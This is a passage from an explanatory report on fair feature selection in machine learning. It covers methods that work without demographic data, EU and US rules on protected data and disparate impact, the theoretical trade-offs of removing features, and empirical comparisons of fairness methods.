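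### Protecting groups nobody has named

Without complaints or related features to go on, the aim has to change from demographic parity to something else. Methods for this situation are designed to improve results for whichever unknown groups a model serves worst, according to *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024). Zhao and colleagues tested one such method, adversarially reweighted learning, which gives more weight to regions of the data where the model makes more errors. On Adult, it raised accuracy slightly but increased the demographic parity difference from 0.089 to 0.141.

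Another approach clusters the records and treats each cluster as a group. In the same comparison, it was less accurate (0.560) and less fair on Adult than the unmodified model. The clusters may reflect age or income even when the organisation is concerned about sex.

Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, select recorded attributes to stand in for the unknown groups. They train a model to predict one attribute of a face, such as whether the person is smiling, and compare its accuracy between faces that differ in another attribute, such as nose size. They pick the attribute with the largest accuracy difference, then others that also have large differences and are statistically independent of those already chosen. Further training separates the combinations of these attributes and the predicted attribute.

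Majumdar and colleagues report a significant reduction in bias across sex and age groups. To explain why their method works, they assume that a selected attribute is fully correlated with the protected one. An organisation can't check this assumption without data on the protected attribute, and a large difference in accuracy may be unrelated to that attribute.

### Deciding which features count as sensitive

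Sometimes the data include many personal characteristics, but nobody has decided which ones need protection. In *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023) propose deciding from the data, using a normalised version of the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, the dependence measure related to FUFS, to score how strongly each feature depends on the outcome. A personal characteristic counts as sensitive if its score is at least the median for all features.

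Pelegrina and colleagues trained a random forest on each of four datasets and found that characteristics with higher scores tended to have larger gaps in error rates. The score therefore roughly indicates where to look for unfairness before training a model. It was high for race and age on COMPAS and for race on a law school dataset, but not for sex on either.

The threshold is harder to defend. On Adult, marital status and relationship passed but sex did not, although high incomes are far more common among the men than among the women. The median also depends on which other columns are in the data, and adding irrelevant ones would lower it. In a dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers, many strongly predictive payment columns raised the median so much that no personal characteristic passed.

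Pelegrina and colleagues conclude that using characteristics that don't produce disparities shouldn't be prohibited. But whether a lender may use someone's sex is also a legal and moral question, even if sex is only weakly linked with past outcomes. The method also needs a column to score, so it can't find an attribute that nobody recorded.

### Selecting without the attribute and checking without it

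With FairRF or the complaint-based method, an organisation can select or constrain features without knowing anyone's group, but it may not be able to check the result. Zhao, Majumdar and their colleagues could report smaller gaps only because their test data included sex or race.

Inferring the attribute doesn't solve this unless the organisation knows how the inference errors relate to the decisions. In the earlier example with two groups of 500, the name-based proxy model was right for 80% of each group, and the measured approval rates were 68% and 32%, a gap of 0.36. If the errors could relate to the decisions in any way, the lender could actually be approving 88% of A and 12% of B, a gap of 0.76 in favour of A, or 48% of A and 52% of B, a gap of 0.04 in favour of B.

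A small random sample with the true attribute narrows this range much more. With 200 people from each group, the standard error is at most five percentage points, regardless of the proxy model's errors. Diana and colleagues cite cryptographic methods that let a third party or the individuals themselves keep the attribute, so the organisation doesn't have to hold it.

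## What the law says about protected data and removing variables

Organisations often lack data on group membership because the law restricts collecting it. A US lender generally can't ask a credit card applicant about race or sex, and a European company needs a special legal ground to record someone's ethnicity or health. These rules depend on the purpose, so an organisation may be allowed to use data on race to check a model but not as an input to it.

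### The European Union's exception for correcting bias

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A bank in the EU can therefore test a credit model for gaps between men and women more easily than for gaps between ethnic groups.

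The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains an exception for correcting bias. It originally covered only providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and only for high-risk systems, which include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness or sort job applications. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

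Under Article 4a, a provider may process special categories of data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if it meets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be effective.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse, and up-to-date security measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
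4. No other party receives or can access the data.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data wouldn't do.

The new article also covers deployers (the organisations that use an AI system) and systems that aren't high-risk. A bank that buys a credit model can now use the exception to test the model on its own customers, subject to the same conditions. Article 4a allows these additional organisations to look for bias but doesn't require them to.

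Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for many such systems will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The EU intends the exception to be available earlier so that providers can prepare. A linked proposal, the Data Omnibus, would change several EU privacy laws, but it was still pending in June, according to the European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026).

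The six conditions fit some stages of using protected data better than others. Checking results for each group counts as detecting bias, and removing a proxy can reasonably count as correcting it. Using protected data to make predictions is harder to justify, because a model that takes ethnicity as an input needs it from every new applicant, while the fifth condition requires the data to be deleted once the bias is corrected. The streaming methods SFCF and FairSFS have a similar problem, since they need the protected attribute for as long as new columns arrive.

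The first condition requires an organisation to explain why it can't use a method that works without the protected attribute, such as FairRF. A good answer is that the organisation couldn't verify the result with such a method. The fourth condition could prevent a bank from sending customers' ethnicity to an outside auditor.

Article 4a doesn't require anyone to remove a variable. Ceccon and colleagues complain that recent regulation doesn't define the practical steps for detecting and reducing bias, but add that policymakers may expect developers to find and eliminate strong proxies.

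### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in US lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits US lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, for example by using race as an input or setting a different cut-off score for each race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral policy that harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

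The lender in the first section approved everyone in the north of a city and no one else. If the lender chose that rule to exclude group B, the rule is disparate treatment even though it doesn't mention group. If the lender chose it because northerners had repaid more often, only a disparate impact claim could succeed.

For almost 50 years, Regulation B, the federal rules that implement ECOA, recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents consumers and opposes the recent changes, describes the rules' official commentary in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The commentary allowed a practice with a disproportionate effect only if it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means couldn't reasonably meet as well. It also mentioned credit scoring, where neutral variables could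 be challenged under the test.

### The federal changes of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026. The final rule, set out in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July.

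Regulation B now states that ECOA doesn't provide for the effects test. According to NCLC, the new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies if a lender "designed or applied" them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristic. A postcode variable that lowers approvals for Black applicants therefore now violates the regulation only if the lender intended that result.

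Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB told Congress it no longer uses disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

The CFPB bases the change on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under employment and housing laws that refer to an action's effects, and the CFPB finds no such language in ECOA. Opponents reply that ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, a phrase the Court used in its leading disparate impact case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). They also cite congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed an effects test. The Supreme Court has never decided whether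 ECOA allows disparate impact claims, and courts don't have to accept the CFPB's reading.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in 2026. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

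Disparate impact claims also remain possible under laws other than ECOA. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured by homes, allows them. The housing department has proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation, but that wouldn't overturn the Court's decision. State laws may cover credit cards, car loans and personal loans, and NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong ones. A national lender therefore still has reason to measure how its variables affect each group.

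### Limits on asking applicants about race and sex

Regulation B makes that measurement difficult because it generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exceptions are for monitoring and for self-tests, in which a lender examines its own compliance. Mortgage lenders, for example, must ask about race and sex for monitoring. The 2026 rule did not change what lenders may ask.

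A mortgage lender can usually compare approvals by race directly, while a credit card lender has to run a self-test or infer race from names and addresses. During the CFPB's consultation, a few commenters asked it to clarify whether lenders may legally use these inferences to check their own compliance.

A second rule, issued in May 2026, removes detailed subcategories from the race and ethnicity data that lenders collect for small-business loans, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's web page on Regulation B. If applicants of Vietnamese origin face a problem that other Asian applicants don't, the broader Asian category could hide it.

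Checking for unfairness can also create evidence against a lender, because a lender that learns a variable is a strong proxy and keeps it may find it harder to deny intent later. One industry commenter told the CFPB that parts of a disparate impact claim could serve as evidence of disparate treatment. Congress amended ECOA in 1996 to encourage lenders to test themselves and correct any problems they find.

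### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under the effects test, a lender could lose a discrimination case even if its model met a real business need, because another model might have met that need just as well with less harm. Lenders therefore search for less discriminatory alternatives. When the search concerns variables, it is a wrapper method. The lender drops a variable that contributes to the gap in approvals, or replaces it with one that measures something similar, then retrains the model and compares its accuracy and approval gap with those of the usual model.

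The table shows an invented search with 100 applicants from each group. The lender approves the 102 applicants with the highest scores each time, so a model can't close the gap by approving everyone.

| Variables | AUC | Approved in A | Approved in B | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.780 | 60 | 42 | 0.18 |
| Postcode dropped | 0.774 | 58 | 44 | 0.14 |
| Postcode swapped for record of rent payments | 0.781 | 57 | 45 | 0.12 |
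| Postcode and income dropped | 0.720 | 56 | 46 | 0.10 |

The model with rent payments is slightly more accurate than the original and has a smaller gap, so the lender would struggle to justify keeping postcode. Dropping income as well narrows the gap further, but the lender could argue that the model no longer meets its business need after a six-point fall in AUC. The model that only drops postcode is harder to judge, because the test in the old commentary was whether an alternative could "reasonably" meet the need as well, with no stated limit on how much accuracy a lender had to give up.

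The model never uses race, but the lender decides which variables to keep by comparing the gaps between racial groups. The legal dispute is over this use of race in variable selection.

### Evidence from mortgage lending

Such searches work because different models can be about equally accurate and still treat groups differently, which is called model multiplicity. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) note that most research looks for alternatives by adjusting the settings of one type of model. They recommend comparing different types first, which they consider cheaper for organisations with few resources. They apply this approach to US mortgage data from 2021 and compare models with and without race as an input.

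In earlier work on mortgage approvals and pricing, the same researchers used distribution matching, which trains a model to give similar distributions of predictions for each demographic group. Samad and colleagues report that this reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without reducing accuracy. If the original gap in approvals was 10 percentage points, a 13% reduction would leave a gap of 8.7 points. A 20% fall in borrowing costs would be very large, so that figure may refer to the difference in costs between groups.

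These results support the view that lenders can sometimes reduce disparities without losing accuracy. They don't show that dropping variables achieves this, because distribution matching uses group membership during training and can keep every variable. Most of the researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, one of the organisations suing the CFPB, so a replication by a lender or a neutral institute would be valuable.

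### Is choosing variables by their effect on groups unequal treatment?

The CFPB fears that disparate impact liability leads lenders to consider race when they design policies, a practice ECOA was meant to prevent. One commenter compared this practice to racial balancing, which the Supreme Court has condemned.

The best argument for this view is symmetry. Everyone agrees that a lender commits disparate treatment if it adds a neutral variable to reduce approvals for Black applicants. If the racial purpose makes that choice unlawful, it is hard to see why a lender may drop a variable to increase them. In the invented search, replacing postcode with rent payments gives group B three more approvals and group A three fewer. Some rejected applicants in A could fairly say they would have received a loan if the lender hadn't compared the models by race.

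Defenders of the search reply that the finished model applies the same variables and cut-off to everyone, so changing only an applicant's race would not change the decision. They add that no applicant has a right to a particular model when several predict repayment equally well. The lender has to choose among them, and a choice made without group data can still favour one group. Defenders also argue that a ban on unjustified effects would be pointless if lenders weren't allowed to measure those effects.

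Some commenters added that credit isn't zero-sum, because approving one applicant needn't mean refusing another. This is true only if the lender can make more loans. In the example, the lender makes 102 loans whichever model it uses, so every additional approval in B means one fewer in A.

The defenders' argument is stronger when the new model is at least as accurate as the old one, because the lender then has a reason for the change unrelated to race. It is weaker when the lender gives up accuracy only to narrow the gap, and weakest when the lender adds a variable that predicts group membership but not repayment. Methods such as SeqSel are probably easier to defend than a search for equal approval rates, because they aim to make decisions depend less on race by screening out features that carry its influence.

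The CFPB's new commentary doesn't clearly resolve the dispute. It covers proxies intended to advantage or disadvantage a group, so a lender that adds rent payments as a variable mainly to raise approvals for Black applicants might be at risk if a court considers the variable a proxy. Mortgage lenders may lose a disparate impact case under the Fair Housing Act if they don't compare alternatives, but a rejected applicant may accuse them of disparate treatment if they choose variables by their effect on each race.

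## Why removing features can cost accuracy and sometimes fairness

A lender that drops a feature to narrow a gap between groups may have to justify any loss of accuracy. In principle, dropping a feature can never make the best possible model more accurate. That model uses the true probability of repayment for every combination of features, and it could always ignore an extra feature and make the same decisions as it would without it.

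Suppose ten applicants look identical on every recorded feature, and six of them will repay. The most accurate model approves all ten and is right about six. Now suppose that adding savings as a feature splits the applicants into two groups of five, and that everyone in the first group will repay but only one person in the second will. A model that uses savings approves only the first group and is right about nine applicants. If instead three people in each group will repay, the model still approves everyone, and savings don't improve its accuracy.

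### What changes when data are limited

Real models have to estimate these probabilities, and each extra feature adds some noise to the estimates. In linear regression with $n$ records, $p$ useless features raise the expected squared error by a fraction of roughly $p/n$, as long as $p$ is much smaller than $n$. Twenty useless features add about 2% with 1,000 records and 10% with 200. Removing them can make a model more accurate, and so can removing features whose information reduces error by less than their noise increases it.

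Removing a feature that looks redundant can also be harmful when data are limited. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives an example in which three features fully determine the outcome, $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$, and a fourth only repeats information from them, $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. The training data are a single record with $z = (1, 0, 0)$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$.

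Many sets of weights fit this record, and the model picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without $s$, it predicts $2z_1$. With $s$, it splits the weight and predicts $z_1 + s$, which equals $2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$. That is exactly right for $z_2$ and worse than ignoring the feature for $z_3$. Removing $s$ therefore raises the error for a group whose members differ mainly in $z_2$ and lowers it for a group whose members differ mainly in $z_3$. (One sentence in the paper has these two effects the wrong way round.)

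The theory covers models with more features than training records, so it is more relevant to images or genetic data than to a table like Adult. In experiments with neural networks on photographs and online comments, Khani and Liang found that removing a misleading feature lowered average accuracy and affected groups very unequally. It also made models depend more on other misleading features. When they removed hair colour from a model that predicts whether a celebrity is wearing lipstick, the model became more sensitive to earrings. Deleting one proxy for a protected attribute may likewise make a model rely more on another.

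### The cost of equal approval rates

Even with unlimited data, demographic parity has a cost if the groups' true outcome rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that any model with a demographic parity difference of zero satisfies

$$\text{error}_A + \text{error}_B \ge |r_A - r_B|$$

where $\text{error}_A$ is the share of wrong predictions in group A and $r_A$ is the share of A with a favourable outcome. The proof is short. If a model predicts a favourable outcome for a share $q$ of group A, it must be wrong about at least $|q - r_A|$ of the group. The same $q$ applies to B, and $|q - r_A| + |q - r_B|$ can't be smaller than the distance between $r_A$ and $r_B$.

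Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B have high incomes. If a model predicts high incomes at the same rate in both groups, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20%, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. A model that predicts a high income for 20% of each group misses at least 10 high earners per 100 people in A and wrongly includes at least 10 people per 100 in B. Raising the rate to 30% can remove the errors in A, but it leaves at least 20 per 100 in B.

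The effect on overall accuracy depends on the groups' relative sizes. If A makes up 90% of the population, a model that predicts a high income for 30% of each group could have an overall error of only 2% while being wrong about a fifth of B.

The bound applies to two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. It holds for any type of model, including one that uses the protected attribute, so no method of feature selection can avoid it. If parity is only approximate, the bound falls by the demographic parity difference, so a difference of 0.05 lowers the minimum in the example to 0.15. The bound doesn't apply to equalized odds, because a perfect model satisfies it.

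It is also only a minimum, and it may be a poor guide to the cost for an imperfect model. On Adult, the minimum is 0.197, the gap between men and women in the share with high incomes. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary neural network already had a total error of 0.275, with a demographic parity difference of 0.189. Training it to hide sex from a second network cut the difference to 0.032 and raised the total error only to 0.295. A stronger setting raised the total error to 0.360 but reduced the difference only to 0.028.

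### When a simpler rule is worse for everyone

Removing a feature can also reduce both the quality of the people selected and the number selected from a disadvantaged group. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants for 50 places and knows whether each has done an internship and whether each has passed a skills test. Quality here is an applicant's chance of doing the job well.

| Internship | Test | Quality | People in A | People in D |
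|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | passed | 0.9 | 20 | 5 |
| yes | failed | 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| no | passed | 0.7 | 5 | 20 |
| no | failed | 0.1 | 5 | 20 |

If the employer uses only the internship, it hires the 50 people who have done one. Their average quality is 0.7 and 20% of them come from group D. If it uses both the internship and the test, it hires the 25 people with a quality of 0.9 and the 25 with 0.7. The average rises to 0.8 and D's share to 50%. Ignoring the test hurts the 20 people in D who could show their ability only by passing it.

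Not every feature in the example needs to stay. The employer could drop the internship, the feature that favours A, and still select the same 50 people using the test alone.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove a general result about such rules. Their model has an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D, and makes three main assumptions:

- People with the same features have the same quality, whichever group they belong to.
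- The ratio of A to D rises strictly with quality, so the better the combination of features, the more A is overrepresented. This is the disadvantage condition.
- No two different sets of applicants have the same average quality by coincidence.

A simple rule groups people into cells by the values of some features and ignores the rest, as feature selection and small decision trees do. It gives everyone in a cell the cell's average quality as a score and admits people from the highest score down. Efficiency is the average quality of those admitted, and equity is the share of them who belong to group D.

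Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that if a simple rule puts people of different quality in the same cell, another rule is at least as good on efficiency and equity for every number of places, and strictly better on both for some number. If the simple rule ignores group membership, each cell contains people from both groups, and the best people from D are better than the cell's average. Moving some of them ahead of the rest of the cell raises both efficiency and equity. If the rule already separates the groups, they use the disadvantage condition to show that it ranks some people in A above people in D with identical features, and they correct that ranking instead.

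### Checking the disadvantage condition

The employer's 100 applicants don't meet the disadvantage condition, because the ratio of A to D doesn't rise steadily with quality. From the lowest quality to the highest, the ratios are 0.25, 4, 0.25 and 4, so the ratio drops as quality goes from 0.5 to 0.7. Group D has a lower mean quality than group A (0.46 against 0.64), but that isn't enough to meet the condition. Also, by coincidence, applicants with an internship have the same average quality as those who only passed the test. The employer does gain from using both features, but this gain isn't an instance of the theorem.

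Restoring a feature can have the opposite effect on equity when the condition holds. Suppose 200 people apply for 74 places, and only those with both qualifications do the job well. Everyone else has a quality just above zero, slightly higher with only an internship than with only a test. From the top row of the table to the bottom, group A now has 72, 18, 8 and 2 people, and group D has 2, 8, 18 and 72. The ratio of A to D rises with quality at every step.

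| Rule | Average quality | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| Internship only | 0.74 | 10% |
| Internship and test | 1.00 | 3% |
| Internship only, but D's two best applicants first | 0.742 | 10.6% |
| Internship and group membership | 0.80 | 0% |

Adding the test greatly improves quality but cuts D's share by more than two thirds. The theorem guarantees the improvement in the third row, which is tiny and requires the employer to look at the test results of people in D and treat them differently from people in A with the same results. An organisation can't conclude from the theorem that adding features back will help a disadvantaged group.

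The last row illustrates Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem. If a rule ignores group membership and combines people of different quality, adding group membership raises efficiency and lowers equity. Among applicants with an internship, 80% of those in A are qualified but only 20% of those in D, so an employer who can't see the test gains by preferring A. An employer who sees both features has no reason to prefer A. The theorem requires the disadvantage condition even for rules that ignore group membership. With the original 100 applicants, people with an internship average 0.7 in both groups, so adding group membership changes nothing.

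A limit on the number of features can make the protected attribute the best one to select. Suppose A and D are equally large groups, and 90% of A and 10% of D have each of three qualifications, which are independent within each group. Anyone with at least two qualifications is suitable. If an employer must choose half of all the people using only one feature, 97% of those chosen are suitable when it chooses everyone in A, compared with 91% when it chooses everyone with a particular qualification.

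Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records. In a field experiment by Agan and Starr, racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect, likely because some employers used race to guess who had a record. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) similarly argues that if the people who receive a model's predictions hold biased beliefs, excluding close proxies may increase disparities by making the predictions less informative.

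### Narrower gaps with more errors

Removing a feature can also narrow the gap in error rates between groups without helping anyone. Suppose a medical test is reliable mainly for group A, and a model using it misdiagnoses 10% of group A and 30% of group B. Without the test, the model misdiagnoses 30% of A and 32% of B. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, but both groups get worse diagnoses.

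In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) work out when anyone could prefer a change that raises both groups' errors. They consider every set of preferences under which lower errors for both groups and a smaller gap count as an improvement. Such a change can be worthwhile only if the inputs are "group-skewed", meaning that one group has the higher error even under the rule that is best for it. If the inputs aren't skewed, some other rule is better on all three measures. If they are, the choice depends on how much a person values equality for its own sake.

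### When the recorded outcomes are biased

All these results measure accuracy against the true outcome, but a model usually learns from a recorded one. Police data contain arrests rather than crimes, and hospital data may contain spending rather than illness. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove that if the record differs from the truth only by noise unrelated to the features, removing a feature never makes an ideal predictor more accurate. They also show that removing one can improve accuracy when the errors are systematic.

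Suppose half the people with two previous arrests live in a heavily policed district. Two arrests there tend to reflect fewer offences, so only 40% of these people reoffend, compared with 50% elsewhere. But police arrest 80% of those who reoffend in the district and 40% of those who reoffend elsewhere, so the rearrest rates are 32% and 20%. A model trained on rearrests with the district as a feature predicts these rates exactly, and so ranks people in the district as higher risk even though they are less likely to reoffend. Without the district, the model predicts 26% for both groups. This is a less accurate prediction of rearrest but a more accurate one of reoffending, with the average squared distance from the true reoffending rates falling from 0.048 to 0.039.

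Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a general condition. Let $Z$ be the feature in question, $X$ the other features, $Y$ the true outcome and $Y'$ the recorded one. If the ideal prediction of $Y'$ is linear in $Z$, dropping $Z$ improves predictions of $Y$, or at least doesn't worsen them, whenever

$$\text{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)$$

have opposite signs. In the example, living in the district goes with more arrests but less crime among people with the same record.

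An analyst can calculate the second covariance but usually not the first, because nobody has recorded $Y$. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore had to simulate the true offences in their test on 25,918 felony cases, and whether dropping location helped depended on the assumptions in the simulation. Their healthcare evidence is stronger because the data, a synthetic version of real patient records, include a measure of illness. They trained two models to predict medical costs and used them to select patients for extra care. One model used 128 features on current health, and the other used 150 by adding past costs and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

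Other work also finds that models compare differently on biased and unbiased labels. *ABCFair* (2024) trained fair models on biased labels in a dataset on school performance that also has unbiased ones. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones, and the methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. In a simulation in *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a fair decision rule seemed less useful than an unfair one when judged by biased labels, but the two were actually about equally useful. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), a model with every available feature predicted the recorded outcome better than a model based on an interpretable rubric, but predicted the true outcome worse.

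Biased labels also change the meaning of Zhao and Gordon's bound. Suppose 30% of people in both groups, A and B, deserve a favourable outcome, but past decision-makers wrongly rejected two thirds of the deserving people in B. The recorded rates are then 30% in A and 10% in B. A model that correctly identifies every deserving person satisfies parity and makes no mistakes, but measured against the records it has an error rate of 20% in B. This apparent loss of 0.20 is due entirely to past prejudice. Whether a measured loss is real therefore depends on how the outcomes were recorded, which can't be determined by comparing accuracy figures.

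### Proxies that cost nothing to remove

Some proxies add no information about the outcome once the model has the other features. Removing one doesn't reduce an ideal model's accuracy, and with limited data it removes noise. If recorded outcomes are fair, such a feature also does little harm in an ordinary model, because giving it much weight wouldn't improve predictions. The feature becomes harmful when training rewards equal approval rates.

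In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) simulate data from employers who hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women generally had longer hair. They trained a model with a fairness constraint that used sex during training but not for predictions. The model nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men with less experience. Deleting hair length would have prevented this without reducing accuracy, though men would still have been hired more often.

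### Using the protected attribute openly

Lipton and colleagues conclude more broadly that an organisation that wants more equal approval rates loses the least accuracy by using the protected attribute openly. It would rank people within each group by their true chance of a favourable outcome and apply a different cut-off to each group. They prove that no rule without access to group membership can be more accurate at the same approval rates. Any other rule approves someone while rejecting a person from the same group with a better chance of a favourable outcome, and swapping the two raises accuracy without changing either group's approval rate.

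The result also covers feature selection that uses group data to choose inputs for a group-blind model. Suppose the employer with 100 applicants and 50 places knows only who did an internship. If it deletes that feature as a proxy, it has to choose at random, so average quality is 0.55 and an expected 50% of those selected come from D. If it keeps the feature and reserves 25 places for each group, D's share is still 50% and average quality rises to 0.61. Selecting on a better feature, the test alone, raises quality to 0.80 with the same share from D, and requires no group data.

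Liang and colleagues reach a related conclusion about regulators who control a model's inputs but not the model. If the model may use group membership, then for every regulator with the preferences described above, banning any other input that matters for decisions is worse than limiting it in some other way, such as reporting test scores in broad bands. If the model may not use group membership, banning test scores can be the best choice for some regulators.

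In Lipton and colleagues' tests, the advantage of separate cut-offs over the constrained model varied. For one test, they took about 9,000 applications to a master's programme and relabelled some admitted women as rejected to simulate discrimination. At the same accuracy, the difference was negligible: the constrained model admitted women at 77.6% of the men's rate, and separate cut-offs at 78.3%. But the constrained model couldn't go beyond 77.6%, while separate cut-offs could reach almost 100% by losing less than one further percentage point of accuracy. Five of the 43 applicants the constrained model newly rejected were women. On the Adult data, separate cut-offs raised the ratio of the groups' rates to 53%, compared with 29% for the constrained model at the same accuracy.

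The proof assumes that the organisation knows each person's true probability of the outcome, which Lipton and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to estimate from unrepresentative data. It covers gaps in approval rates and doesn't directly apply to equal opportunity. It also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, which is doubtful where people suspect past discrimination.

Separate cut-offs also require knowing every new applicant's protected attribute, and in lending they are clearly disparate treatment. Many people would think them unfair even where they are legal, because an applicant can lose a place to someone from another group with a lower score. Lipton and colleagues reply that a group-blind model with a parity constraint does the same thing less openly and less precisely, by rewarding people who resemble the group the constraint favours. This is a good argument against such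 constraints, but it applies less to removing a proxy that doesn't help predict the outcome, since that gives no one an advantage for resembling a group.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds an objection about incentives. A group-blind admissions model could reach parity by favouring applicants in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalising applicants in machine learning, including women. Separate cut-offs for each group avoid that penalty, but they are still meant to close gaps in approval rates whatever the cause, which the paper warns can do long-term harm to the people it was meant to help.

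## How the methods compare in independent tests

In theory, removing features can help or harm, depending on the data. Most empirical evidence comes from researchers testing their own methods. Only a few studies compare feature selection with the alternatives or try it in a new setting.

### Fair feature selection against other methods

Jones and colleagues compared 28 modelling pipelines, most of which combined a type of model with a fairness method. Their own filter was only a simple baseline, so they had little reason to favour it. The competing methods reweighed the records, edited feature values to remove differences between groups, or constrained the model during training. They tested the pipelines on Adult, German Credit, a list of Titanic passengers and four artificial datasets.

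The main fairness measure was the lower of two groups' approval rates divided by the higher. In US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Models without a fairness method rarely reached 0.8. Reweighing and editing usually raised the ratio considerably, with a median loss of less than 0.02 in accuracy and precision.

The most accurate models that reached 0.8 were usually 0.02 to 0.04 less accurate than the best models without a fairness method. On the Titanic data, the loss was 0.13 to 0.16. Women's survival rate was 0.51 higher than men's, so predicting survival at similar rates for both causes many errors.

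None of the 16 winning models used the filter, and 13 were constrained during training (see the section on scoring). The comparison was somewhat unequal because Jones and colleagues paired reweighing with seven types of model but the filter only with a random forest. They also show the filter's results only in charts, which makes it hard to check their view that the filter is comparable to other ways of changing the data.

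They also propose a single score for comparing methods, called fair efficiency:

$$\Theta = \frac{2K_pK_f}{K_p+K_f}$$

$K_p$ measures predictive performance and $K_f$ measures fairness. Both range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over every strength setting of the fairness method, and $K_f$ is also averaged over every approval cut-off. A model that approves everyone scores 0 because it has no predictive performance. Ordinary models scored about as well as fair ones on this measure. But a lender uses one cut-off and one strength setting, and a method that works very well at a single setting can have a poor average.

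Larger comparisons haven't found a method that is best in every setting. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) describes Chen and colleagues' test of 17 methods, whose effectiveness varied with the task, the model and the protected attribute.

### Removing proxies from health and census data

Yuan, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare*, tested proxy removal on 3,772 thyroid records with 29 features. They ranked the features by importance and, from the top five, removed those highly correlated with sex or age. They then checked whether the model performed equally well for each group.

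Removing the proxies for sex made the model worse, almost entirely for women. Recall (the true positive rate) dropped from 96.7% to 95.9% for women and stayed at about 98.8% for men, so the gap grew from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points. Removing the proxies for age lowered recall from 95.9% to 93.7% for patients up to 40 and raised it slightly for those aged 41 to 70. A likely reason is that features related to sex and age also help diagnose thyroid disease.

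Yuan and colleagues warn that their datasets are small and that the differences may not be statistically significant. They also report fairness as a variance between groups, which exaggerates changes. With two groups, the variance is half the square of the gap, so a 30% fall in variance is only a 16% fall in the gap. On a larger set of hospital records, removing sex and related features cut the variance in precision by about 70% for XGBoost but more than tripled the variance in recall for logistic regression.

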